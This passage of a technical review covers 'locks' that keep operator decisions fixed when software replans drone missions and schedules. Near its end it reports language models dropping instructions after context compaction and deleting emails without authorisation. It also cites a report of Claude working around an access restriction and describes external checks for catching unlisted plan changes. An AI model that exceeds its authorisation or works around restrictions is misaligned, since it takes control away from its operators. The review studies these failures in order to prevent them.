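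A further test started from solutions that the computer had already spent five hours improving. Experienced users, some of whom were the researchers, guided the search for another half hour. In job scheduling, they reduced the average finishing time from 958 to 952.33, while ten more hours of unguided search reduced it to 954. In Crossing, they reduced the average number of crossings from 253.13 to 251.13, but ten more hours of unguided search reduced it to 250.75. Klau and colleagues attribute the Crossing result to one problem on which the unguided search found a much better solution.

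#### Packing, routing and protein folding

Users did well at packing rectangles into a strip of fixed width. In their 2009 survey, Klau and colleagues report one trial on each of 15 problems. An automatic method first worked on each problem for two hours, leaving packings that averaged between 3.3% and 4.3% above the minimum height, depending on the problem set. Users then tried to get one percentage point closer to the minimum by freezing the well-packed areas and having the program work on the rest. This took them about 15 minutes on average and never more than 30.

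The users knew what score they had to reach, which gave them a reason to continue until they reached it. The survey also does not compare their progress with what the automatic method would have achieved in another 15 minutes. The trials show that people could improve these packings quickly, but not how much of the improvement required a person.

Guidance also helped with vehicle routing in the project's earliest paper, *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000). After 90 minutes of automatic preparation and 90 minutes of guidance, the solutions used 11.88 vehicles on average. The same algorithm running alone for 20 hours averaged 12.06, and the best known solutions averaged 11.5. But users found the search hard to guide for a simplified form of protein folding, perhaps because the geometry was unintuitive.

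#### Separating locks from hand editing

None of these results measures the effect of locks alone, because users could also edit solutions by hand and return to earlier ones. In Delivery, a good tactic was to remove a whole cluster of distant customers from the route, give them low mobility and restart the search. The program was unlikely to remove the cluster itself, since removing only one or two of the customers would hardly shorten the route. The hand edit moved the search to a different set of solutions, and the lock kept it from immediately putting the customers back. Most such attempts failed, but a series of them often produced a new best solution.

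Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, came closer to isolating the effect of the locks. Three experienced users received ten delivery schedules with 100 customers each. All they could do was set mobilities and then start a search of up to two minutes. Their searches improved 63% of the schedules. Unrestricted searches improved 50%, because the researchers had chosen the schedules to produce that figure.

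All three users' searches were well ahead of the unrestricted ones for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes only one user's was still ahead. This would be expected if the restrictions directed the search to promising changes but also excluded some good ones. Two novices did better over about 40 trials each. On a scale where 1 is the largest improvement any search found for a schedule, their two-minute searches averaged 0.52, compared with 0.40 for unrestricted searches.

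The three experienced users did not consistently agree on which customers to restrict. They gave 86% of the customers the same mobility on one schedule but agreed on none on another. In a separate task, they tried to pick out customers whose reassignment could improve the schedule. Two users were right 15.8% and 19.1% of the time and the third 9.2%, compared with 10.9% for random picks. An operator's feeling that part of a plan cannot be improved is therefore weak evidence for locking it.

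A lock set only to speed up a search should not outlast that search. Scott and colleagues suggest relaxing the user's restrictions as time passes, which would keep the early advantage and let the program search the options those restrictions had excluded. The tool would need a record of which locks were set only for speed. Relaxing the lock on A after 40 seconds would defeat its purpose, because the glare at site Y does not depend on how long the solver has run.

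### Human plans as a starting point

A person can also help a heuristic solver by giving it a plan to start from. Ameri and colleagues, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, tested this with 16 people on the underwater missions described at the start. Each person had four to ten minutes per mission. They built a plan from scratch in three missions and tried to improve an existing plan in the other three.

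The solver was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of plans and makes random changes to some of them over many generations. It ran once from its own starting plans for every plan that a person had submitted, and once from each person's plan. Comparing the results gives:

| Mission | Tasks | Solver alone compared with people alone | Effect of starting from people's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
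| Small, planning | 10 | Better | None |
| Medium, planning | 23 | Better | Not significant (p = 0.18) |
| Large, planning | 32 | Better | Better (p = 0.00013) |
| Small, replanning | 10 | Better | None |
| Medium, replanning | 21 | No significant difference (p = 0.81) | Better (p = 0.00008) |
| Large, replanning | 32 | Better | Better (p = 0.0004) |

The clearest gain was in medium replanning, where the median cost, which reflects travel time, fell about 9%, from 54,000 to 49,000. Working alone, the solver always started from the same existing plan and ended with nearly the same result. People's plans were more varied and helped it find better results. In the small missions, the solver reached the same cost with or without human help, probably because that cost was already the lowest possible.

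This study tested seeding rather than locking, so the solver could change any part of a person's plan, including deliberate choices. That freedom was part of why the method worked. In the medium planning mission, a good proportion of the infeasible human plans led to the best solutions found. If the solver had treated those plans as hard locks, it would have found no feasible plan.

The combined method also had some advantages in the comparison. It had the person's planning time as well as the solver's, and participants could check how far their plans were from the best one the solver had found in two hours. Operators on a real mission would not have that information. Ameri and colleagues think that, with enough computing time, the solver alone would probably do about as well as the combined method.

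In their survey, Klau and colleagues leave open whether human guidance becomes more or less useful as algorithms get faster. The results above suggest that, for a problem of fixed size, guidance becomes less useful for improving the search. The HuGS comparisons ran on a 1,000 MHz PC, and a modern computer would do 20 or 60 minutes of that work much faster. Locks also let operators use information missing from the model, and faster computing doesn't affect that benefit.

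### Locks in an airline's solver

*Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Google and Lufthansa developed together and that Swiss International Air Lines uses daily. One part reassigns aircraft to upcoming flights, mainly to save fuel.

The simpler form of this solver cannot change the type of aircraft on any flight and must keep certain consecutive flights on the same aircraft. These restrictions work as hard locks set by the software. They ensure that the crews already assigned are qualified for their aircraft and have time to make their connections, so the controllers can use every plan the solver proposes. But they also rule out some savings that a detailed model of the crews would allow.

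A more detailed version checks the crews separately. It first allows only a few changes of aircraft type, then slowly raises the limit. As in the HuGS results, a narrow search is useful early on. Here, it also means that the first solutions contain fewer changes for the controllers to carry out.

Between January 2022 and January 2025, controllers accepted 222,714 changes the software suggested, 26% of all the changes they made. Davies and colleagues credit the aircraft solver with saving 8.5 million Swiss francs in operating costs over that period. Controllers sometimes altered a proposed plan because of factors the system had no data on. The software also showed them the full operating cost of a flight for the first time.

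When a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance, the solver's plan was over $200,000 cheaper than that of a controller with more than ten years' experience, by the estimate of the software's own cost tool. This is a single case, and the estimate could not have included anything the controller knew that was missing from the model. But the difference is large enough that the controller would need a good reason to keep their own plan.

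### When a tool should show prices

An estimate of how much a lock worsens the plan is most useful when an operator is about to set the lock, deciding whether to release it, or taking over the plan from someone else. The software should also report when an estimate has risen sharply since the operator last saw it. If it updated every estimate after each small disturbance, operators would rarely need to act on the updates. When time is short, the software should deliver the locked plan first and calculate the estimates afterwards.

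For an operator who is considering a release, the relevant figure is what the plan would gain if that lock went and the others stayed. The tool finds this by solving the problem again without the lock, so the cost in computation depends on how many combinations it tests. For a plan with 12 locks and a solver that takes ten seconds:

| What the tool calculates | Plans to compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
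| The price of all 12 locks together | 2 | 20 seconds |
| The saving from releasing each lock alone | 13 | 2 minutes |
| The same, plus every pair of locks | 79 | 13 minutes |
| Every combination of locks | 4,096 | 11 hours |

The tool can often stop after making two plans, one with all the locks and one with none. With an exact solver, releasing one lock can never save more time than releasing them all, so if the 12 locks together add only one minute, there may be no need to measure each one separately. If the plan without locks already satisfies all of them, the locks add no time.

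The solver does not always have to finish its search, either. Many solvers calculate a lower bound, a score that no plan can beat, while they search. After the wind, the best plan with A at Y takes 23 minutes. If the solver has shown that no plan takes less than 18 minutes, the lock adds at most five. An operator who would accept ten extra minutes may not need a more exact figure.

Estimates of the time a lock adds need more care when they come from a heuristic solver. If repeated runs on the same problem differ by three minutes, a measured increase of two minutes means very little. If the plan with the lock comes out faster, the search without the lock fell short, because the locked plan is always feasible without the lock. The tool should report that the search fell short, not that the lock saves time. It can avoid such results by starting the unlocked search from the locked plan and keeping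 that plan unless the search finds a better one.

A number alone does not tell the operator what would change. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposes a comparison of two plans that lists the actions they share, those removed, those added, and the difference in cost. For the lock on A after the wind, it would look like this:

| | If the operator releases A |
|---|---|
| Assignments kept | None |
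| Assignments removed | A-Y, B-X, C-Z |
| Assignments added | A-X, B-Z, C-Y |
| Difference in flight time | 4 minutes less |
| Recorded reason for the lock | Only A's camera can handle the glare off the water |

The last row is an addition to that proposal. Without it, the operator sees only the four-minute saving. The other rows show that this saving would require assigning all three drones to new sites. Chimani and colleagues found that small gains were often not worth such disruption, for example when the pilots and airports already had the following week's schedule.

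Comparisons of this kind also fit the questions people ask about plans. Krarup and colleagues showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions. In 151 of them, people wanted to know why the plan did one thing and not another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action. If the action is there because of a lock, the tool can give the reason for the lock and show what the plan loses by keeping it.

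### Locks that have outlived their reason

The glare at site Y is gone by 16:00. If nobody releases the lock on A, it still adds four minutes to the evening flight in the same wind but no longer benefits the mission. If people reuse the plan every day, this adds two hours of flight time a month. Nobody is likely to notice, because the plan is feasible and the solver returns it as the best available.

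An operator can list locks by the time their release would save to decide which reasons to check first, but the list doesn't show which locks are outdated. Releasing the lock on A would save four minutes at both noon and 16:30 if the wind stays the same, although the reason for the lock holds only at noon. To find out whether a lock is outdated, someone has to check the recorded reason or look at the water.

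A list of the time each lock adds can miss outdated locks in two ways. A lock may add no time now, like the one on B at Z after the wind, but add four minutes once the wind drops. One outdated lock can also hide the time another adds, as with A at Y and B at X before the wind. The tool should therefore also try releasing several doubtful locks at once, such as all those past their expiry time or without a recorded reason. This takes only one extra plan, and if the saving is large, the operator knows the group is worth examining.

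Software can create locks that nobody remembers setting. In the airlift tool, when a user moved a delivery by hand, the program gave it low mobility so that the next search could not easily undo the move. The program also reoptimised only the part of the schedule on the screen, which left everything else fixed. Both rules help during editing, but a delivery that someone moved as an experiment in March could still be fixed in June if the program kept the setting. The program could prevent this by recording which locks it created and dropping them when the user finishes that round of editing. If the user wants a move to last, the tool can ask for a reason then.

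## How operators perform when the system keeps replanning

During a mission, unlike in the guided search experiments, the situation changes while the operator works. The operator has to judge each new plan while also watching cameras, answering messages and identifying targets. Researchers have tested how well people do this with simulated drones, boats and helicopters. The experiments below show when people override a planner, what they gain from it and what mistakes they make, but none compared the same software with and without locks.

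### Overriding part of a plan when drones drop out

Ramchurn and colleagues tested their version of max-sum with 40 people working in pairs. In this version, each manual allocation locks a drone to a task. Each pair used six simulated drones to search for 20 hidden targets, starting from hints such as a report of casualties north-east of the base. One person assigned the drones on a planning screen while the other watched the video and labelled targets.

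Every pair did four runs of up to ten minutes. In two runs, the pair assigned every drone by hand. In the other two, max-sum proposed an allocation and the pair could override parts of it. Three of the six drones dropped out at unexpected times in one run of each kind.

The researchers required approval for each new plan after a drop-out because they expected commanders to find some plans unacceptable. They considered this control crucial to people's trust in the software. They also warned participants that max-sum's plans might differ from their own, because operators who do not understand an algorithm's limits are likely to accept most of its suggestions, even wrong ones.

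| Average per run | By hand, no drop-outs | Max-sum, no drop-outs | By hand, with drop-outs | Max-sum, with drop-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual allocations | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Workload reported by the person assigning drones | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Max-sum cut the number of manual allocations by about four-fifths. In the runs where drones dropped out, it also saved an average of 32 mouse clicks. But pairs did not find significantly more targets with it, with or without drop-outs. In the runs with drop-outs, they completed an average of 5.9 tasks using max-sum and 2.6 by hand, but this difference was just short of significant (p = 0.052) because the results varied so much.

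The workload figures suggest that max-sum made undisturbed missions more demanding but had almost no effect on workload in missions with drop-outs. Some of the extra work may have come from monitoring the software. One participant described watching "the next allocation from the corner of my eye, just to make sure".

The drop-outs reduced the number of targets found, but fatigue may explain part of the reduction. Performance declined over the session, and the run with drop-outs always came second for each method. The comparison between max-sum and manual allocation is more reliable, because half the pairs started with each method.

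Participants said they could leave the easy tasks to max-sum and concentrate on the hard ones. After overriding one drone, they sometimes overrode more because they disagreed with what max-sum then did with the others. They wanted to give instructions in advance, such as "if this UAV drops out then do this". Some got a similar effect by sending two drones to an important area in case one failed. A planning tool could let operators give such instructions as conditional locks, for example "if A drops out, B photographs Y".

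The experiment does not show whether the overrides improved the results, because every pair that used max-sum could override it. Testing that would require another condition in which operators could only accept or reject the whole plan.

### Choosing the tasks and leaving the vehicles to the planner

OPS-USERS lets the operator choose the tasks but not which vehicle does each one. Cummings, How and colleagues tested it in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* with two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The mission was to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The operator approved the list of tasks and could add a search anywhere on the map. The vehicles then bid for the tasks, and each task went to the highest bidder.

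Operators could also drag an unassigned task into a proposed plan to see whether it would fit. If there was too little time or fuel, or if more important tasks left no room, the task popped back out. Dragging a task in resembles an inclusion lock that the planner can reject.

Cummings and colleagues report that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%. They compared nine people, who changed about 30% of the proposed plans, with a single operator who accepted every plan and never added a search:

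| Measure | Effect of human guidance |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompting rate |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with a prompt every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Operators helped with searching because the planner, to keep up with the mission, planned routes only four waypoints ahead. It could neglect distant areas that nobody had searched, but an operator could see such an area on the map and add a search there. Operators had little to improve in tracking several moving targets or positioning the armed drone. Tracking depends on fast, precise calculation, which the planner already did well, and positioning followed clear rules.

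The 50% figure comes from only the nine of 31 participants who followed the researchers' instruction to review new plans when prompted. The analysis left out the other 22, who performed significantly worse, so it does not show whether a typical participant did better than the software alone. It also does not separate the benefit of adding searches from the benefit of changing the proposed plans.

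### How often to ask for a decision

The same experiment varied how often the software prompted operators to look at a new plan. A button turned green and a sound played every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times in a ten-minute session. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

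People who had played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner, while those with negative attitudes to drones tended to do worse. These are only associations, since participants chose how to respond to the prompts, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ignore them.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that about 35% of the participants in that experiment found the planner frustrating. In a follow-up, they gave 29 people a dial that set the time between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turned the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with the dial starting at 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

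Operators changed the setting in 62% of the sessions, but its starting value strongly influenced their choices. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when they started at 30, 45 when they started at 45, and 93 when they started at 120. They found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when they started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45.

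Giving operators control over the prompts helped with workload, which no longer depended on the starting rate, but did not improve overall performance. Maere, Clare and Cummings report in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well, so the best rate may depend on whether destroying or tracking targets matters more.

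The starting rate had no significant effect on how often operators opened a new plan. The poor results at 30 seconds may therefore have come more from the interruptions than from extra replanning, although the experiment did not test this separately.

If the harm comes from interruptions, a lock could help by preventing prompts about plans the operator would reject anyway. The experiments used a fixed schedule, but OPS-USERS was designed to alert the operator when a new plan was expected to be at least 10% better. In the drone example, the 19-minute plan is 17% better than the existing one after the wind rises, so without the lock the software would keep suggesting that another drone photograph site Y. With A locked to Y, no allowed plan is faster than the existing one, so the software would have nothing to suggest.

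At 16:00 the glare is gone and the operator would want to know about the 19-minute plan, but the tool still does not notify them. It should therefore prompt the operator when a lock reaches its expiry time.

### Changing the objective during a mission

An operator who dislikes the planner's choices can also change its objective. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, tested this with 30 people and a new version of OPS-USERS. The planner's objective had five parts: covering a wide area, carrying out the operator's own search and waiting tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

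Ten people used a fixed objective, ten could prioritize one of the five goals at a time, and ten could prioritize any combination. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance. Operators who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately and rated their own performance and confidence higher. Those limited to one goal found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders were to search as widely as possible. However, they changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for operators who could combine goals.

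The one-goal group also made the most serious errors. For the first ten minutes of the changing mission, the orders forbade destroying any hostile target, but three people, all in this group, did so. The numbers are small, and the researchers could not tell whether the interface, the training or inexperience caused the violations. A hard lock against strikes until minute ten would have prevented all three, however often the operators changed the objective.

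Changing the objective could also undo the operator's earlier decisions. When an operator gave priority to covering a wide area, the vehicles followed their own routes instead of carrying out the searches the operator had created. A lock would let an operator keep a harbour search, for example, while changing the objective so that the other vehicles spread out.

Some participants did not trust the planner even when they had more control over it. One who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Clare and colleagues observed that trust fell when a plan did not seem logical, whatever its quality. Tricking the planner also makes the plan harder for others to understand. If an operator adds an unnecessary search just to keep a vehicle nearby, the next operator sees the search but not the reason for it. Locking the vehicle's position and recording the reason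 would show what the first operator wanted.

### A planner that completes the pilot's plan

*The MMP*, by Strenzke and Schulte at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, describes a case in which the operator is also aboard one of the aircraft. The commander of a troop transport helicopter controls three drones that scout its route and landing site. The commander enters the drones' tasks one at a time, in order but without exact times. A planner works out what is missing, and an assistant uses the results to determine whether the commander needs help.

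Two copies of the planner run at once. One treats the commander's tasks as hard constraints and completes the plan around them, while the other plans from the mission order alone. If both found the best plan open to them, the difference in quality would measure how much the commander's decisions together worsened the plan.

The assistant is meant to stay silent unless the commander's plan needs another task soon or seems too poor. It can then warn the commander, for example with "UAV1 needs follow-up task", suggest a task or act itself. At the time, it compared complete plans only in special cases. The researchers planned to have it wait a set time, such as 20 seconds, and then offer an alternative plan if that plan was better by a large enough margin. A smaller margin would catch more poor plans but interrupt the commander more often.

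Because the planner was a heuristic, the human plan could also turn out better. In one example, the plan built around the commander's tasks was better after 16 seconds than the one built without them, so the measured loss from including those tasks was again negative.

The planner started from scratch at each request, so a new plan could differ from the last in many ways and confuse the commander. Strenzke and Schulte say this rarely happened, because every completed plan had to contain the tasks the commander had entered. This directly supports using locks to keep replanning manageable, although it is the developers' observation and not a measured result.

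When the timing made hard constraints impossible to meet, the planner kept searching instead of reporting that no plan existed, so the developers had to set a time limit. They also ran one of the 12 parallel searches on the assumption that the helicopter would fly close to its maximum speed, which might produce an emergency plan. A commander offered such a plan would need to know that it depended on that speed.

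Four German Army helicopter pilots who tried the system rated its suggestions as rather useful and thought they slightly reduced their workload. After two training missions, each pilot flew two missions without the assistant and then two with it, so practice may account for some of the benefit. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) describes full simulated missions with eight German Army pilots, who considered the planner's advice and solutions more useful than hindering. Both studies had few pilots and relied mainly on their opinions.

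Requests from outside the helicopter make the commander's job harder. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) let other users request help from drones that a helicopter crew controls. A planning program looks for ways to fit each request into the crew's mission and evaluates them to help the crew decide. Roth and Schulte tested the program with military pilots in a helicopter simulator, at several levels of automation. A crew that needs one drone above the landing site could lock that task, and the program would then propose only solutions that keep the drone there.

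### Mistakes that locks can prevent or cause

Requiring approval does not ensure that anyone reads the plan. In the OPS-USERS experiment, one operator accepted everything, generally in less than half a second. The nine cooperative participants found up to 50% more targets than this operator, so an operator who approves plans this way could miss up to a third of the targets those participants would have found.

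A hard lock protects a decision even when the operator approves the next plan without reading it, but it protects only that decision. It could also make operators less careful if they assume that everything important is already safe. To counter this, an approval screen could summarize what has changed and what has not, and require separate confirmation of any change that would be hard to reverse.

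Operators may lock too much when they correct a plan one vehicle at a time. Some people using max-sum complained that it sent drones to areas they had already explored. Each manual allocation corrected one such assignment, but max-sum could still send another drone to an explored area the next time it replanned. A single lock that closed the explored areas would have prevented all of these assignments and still let max-sum choose the drones. After several similar overrides, a tool could ask the operator whether they share a reason and offer one lock to replace them.

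Software can also cause problems by treating every decision as deliberate. The helicopter planner kept every task the commander had entered, even those added only to give a drone something to do. The second, unconstrained plan helps because it can reveal that an unimportant task is making the whole mission worse.

The sessions with max-sum and OPS-USERS lasted no more than 20 minutes, which is too short to show how often people forget their locks. In the dial experiment, many operators stayed at or near the setting they were given, and an operator who takes over a plan may likewise keep a colleague's locks. At a change of shift, the tool could ask the new operator to confirm or release each lock that has expired or has no recorded reason.

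Finally, operators can miss changes to the unlocked part of the plan. In the max-sum experiment, the people assigning drones sometimes helped their partners label targets, and could not watch their own screens while they did. Ramchurn and colleagues observed more of this shared work when max-sum did the planning. Helping may have been a good use of the time max-sum saved, but it gave the operators less chance to notice a bad allocation.

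Suppose the operator has locked A to site Y and is helping a colleague when the wind rises. The solver could then swap the sites of B and C at no cost in flight time. On returning, the operator might check that A is still going to Y and approve the plan. A list of differences from the last approved plan would show both changes at once:

| Drone | Approved plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| A (locked) | Y | Y |
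| B | X | Z |
| C | Z | X |

On a large mission, hiding the locked rows would shorten the list, but the operator should still read all the others. In the earlier ridge example, only drone D's row would show that A's pictures would no longer reach the base.

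## Language-model planners and independent checks

People now use language models, which are programs that produce text in response to a request, to write and revise plans. An operator who checks only drone A can miss a swap of B and C, whatever software made the new plan, but if a language model made it, A may have moved too.

A solver with the constraint x(A,Y) = 1 cannot return a plan that sends drone A elsewhere, because the constraint removes such plans from its search. A language model instead writes its answer in short pieces, choosing each by how likely it is to follow the text so far. Adding "keep drone A at site Y" to that text makes a plan with A at Y much more likely, but other plans remain possible. The instruction therefore works like a soft lock, except that no one has set its penalty or can look it up.

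Operators still have good reason to use these models, which can act on requests that the planning software has no variable for, such as the earlier request to approach a task from the south.

### How often models keep to stated constraints

Travel planning offers a direct comparison of ways to revise a plan after a disruption. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, took accepted itineraries and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. They compared three methods:

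- A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a solver builds a new itinerary from them.
- IPyHOPPER, the repair program described earlier, works without a language model.
- A language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing and deleting items.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model, the results for itineraries that could be repaired were:

| Method | Repaired after one disruption | Old plan kept | Repaired after two or three at once | Old plan kept |
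|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and solver | 96% | 65% | 93% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96% | 93% | 89% | 87% |
| Model editing directly | 84% | 93% | 67% | 86% |

The figures for how much of the old plan each method kept cover only successful repairs. The solver changed about a third of the itinerary after a single disruption because it had no instruction to preserve any of it. The model that edited the itinerary directly left most of it unchanged but failed more often. The travellers had not locked any bookings, so these figures measure how much of the plan stayed the same, not whether the methods would keep locked bookings fixed.

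*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models obey constraints, using ten models and 307 household tasks. A model learned of a constraint, such as "there is no iron at home", only when its plan broke it, and then tried again. On average, models broke constraints they had already learned about 0.8 times per task. Of these violations, 0.5 per task involved users' preferences and 0.3 involved facts about the home. An operator's lock is more like a preference, because nothing in the physical situation reveals it.

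Repeating every known constraint with each request typically raised the share of tasks that ended with a plan meeting all the constraints by 5% to 15%. But when the researchers pointed out another weakness in a plan, such as a step that would not work, the models often fixed it but broke a constraint they had previously met. The share of plans that met all the constraints fell by about 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. Similarly, *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) reports that travel plans that met the budget often exceeded it after the user added another requirement. An operator who asks a model to shorten C's route should therefore check A's assignment again, even if it was correct in the previous version.

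#### Long sessions

Instructions can also lose their effect as a session continues. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a software debugging session, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Over the same period, the model always followed an instruction to include an incident number. This suggests wording a lock as a requirement ("A photographs Y") instead of a prohibition ("do not move A"), although a formatting rule may not behave like a lock on a mission plan.

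Models can repeat an instruction without following it, so asking a model which locks are in force is a poor test of whether it will respect them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) studied this gap in conversations of up to 50 turns. By its strict measure, seven models retained between 62.4% and 100% of constraints, and one especially unreliable model accounted for much of the loss. Structured reminders improved results by up to 24.4 percentage points for constraints that never changed.

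A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a lock, the model continues planning without that lock.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked a model to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the model still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

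More capable models also lose rules this way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models three rules for a programming task, including a ban on internet access. The models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist in their summaries, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Newer models may do better.

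Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The researchers suggest that models keep what they need to continue the work, and they need a prohibition only to continue it correctly. A model can often work out what it was building from the files it has already written, but not what it was told to avoid. A planning tool has the same weakness if an operator's lock exists only in the conversation.

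Keeping the locks in a separate list solves much of this problem. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraint to a list, which the software attached to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. This method still does not enforce a hard lock, because the model breaks about one lock in 20.

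Dividing the work among several models creates more opportunities to lose a lock. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for safety constraints that lose their force as models delegate tasks and pass information to one another. If one model plans the routes and another assigns the drones, both need the lock list.

### Enforcing a lock from outside the model

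The planning tool can let the model edit only the unlocked fields. If drone A is locked to site Y, the tool could offer functions for assigning B and C to sites other than Y, and no function for assigning A, so that A stays at Y whatever the model writes. It is less reliable to let the model rewrite the whole plan and then restore the locked fields. If the model assigns A to X, B to Z and C to Y, and the tool puts A back at Y, two drones go to Y and none to X. But restricting fields cannot enforce a mission-level lock such as "keep one drone in reserve".

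The model should have no other way to change the plan or the lock list. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee.

The model can instead translate the operator's request into constraints and let a conventional solver make the plan. The solver enforces each constraint exactly as written, but the translation may be wrong. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. This halved the performance of four models, whether they planned directly or translated the problem into a formal language. Current models are stronger, but a single mistranslation can still let the solver change a decision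 the operator locked.

Suppose the operator types "only A can photograph Y" and the model writes x(B,Y) = 0, which excludes B from Y but still allows C. After the wind rises, the solver sends C to Y and finds no violation. Before using the new constraint, the tool could display its effect, here "drones that may go to Y: A, C", so that the operator would see the mistake immediately. For locks already on the list, the tool can write the constraints from the stored records without using the model.

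### Comparing each new plan with the lock list

The tool can also let the model propose any plan it likes and check the result with an ordinary program. The program needs the last approved plan, the new plan, the lock list and the model's own list of changes. It should read the approved plan and the locks from its own storage, because the model may have altered any copy it handled. The check has six steps:

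1. Test the new plan against every constraint in the mission model. If it breaks one, reject it and name the constraint.
2. Test the new plan against every lock in force. If it breaks any, reject it and name them all.
3. List every difference between the approved plan and the new one.
4. Mark each difference that is missing from the model's list of changes.
5. Show the differences to the operator, with the marked ones first, and wait for approval.
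6. After a rejection, send the reasons to the model and check its next plan from step 1. After three rejections, pass the problem to a conventional solver or the operator.

In the drone example, the approved plan is A-Y, B-X, C-Z, and the operator has locked A to Y. After the wind rises, the check would treat these four possible answers from a model as follows:

| New plan | Minutes | Changes the model lists | Result |
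|---|---|---|---|
| A-X, B-Z, C-Y | 19 | A, B and C | Reject at step 2, because A has left Y |
| A-Y, B-X, C-Y | 18 | C | Reject at step 1, because nobody photographs Z |
| A-Y, B-Z, C-X | 23 | None | Show the operator, with B and C marked |
| A-Y, B-X, C-Z | 23 | None | Show the operator, with no differences |

The 18-minute plan keeps the lock and appears to be the fastest, so a program that checked only the locks would accept it. The program therefore has to test the ordinary constraints as well. The third plan is feasible and keeps the lock, but the model swapped B and C without listing the change.

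Step 6 limits the number of attempts because a model may keep making the same mistake. If 30% of its plans broke a lock and each attempt were independent, all three attempts would fail only 2.7% of the time. But in AdaPlanBench, about 18% of tasks ended early because the model twice in a row broke only constraints it already knew about. Each new attempt also has to go through the whole check, since correcting one fault can introduce another.

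The check can prevent a violation only if every plan must pass through it. In the email experiment, the model could delete messages directly. If the delete function had required the user's confirmation, none of the 30 sessions would have ended in unauthorised deletions, even with the instruction missing from the summary. A planning model should likewise be able to send commands to a drone only through an approved plan.

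#### What the check misses

The check cannot detect when a locked task no longer serves its purpose. In the ridge example, the model could send drone D away from its relay position and list the move correctly. The plan would pass steps 1 and 2, and step 4 would mark nothing, so the operator would see what looks like a sensible response to the wind.

If the lock record includes the need for a relay, step 2 can test for that too. If it does not, a second language model might help by flagging changes that could defeat a lock's stated purpose. It may identify the need for a relay for pictures from behind a ridge, even though the mission model does not include this. Because the second language model can also be wrong, it should only add warnings and never approve a plan that the check has rejected.

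A model could also change what a lock does without changing its wording. If the model can edit the list of sites, it could move Y's coordinates by 200 metres, so that "A photographs Y" remains true in the plan but A goes to the wrong place. The comparison should therefore include the definitions that each lock relies on, such as site coordinates and camera settings.

Finally, the check covers only the locks on the list. The small model that Wang and colleagues used missed 5% to 10% of constraints, so a tool that extracts locks from conversation should show each one to the operator for confirmation. An operator who says "leave A where it is" and sees no new lock can then add it by hand.

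### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

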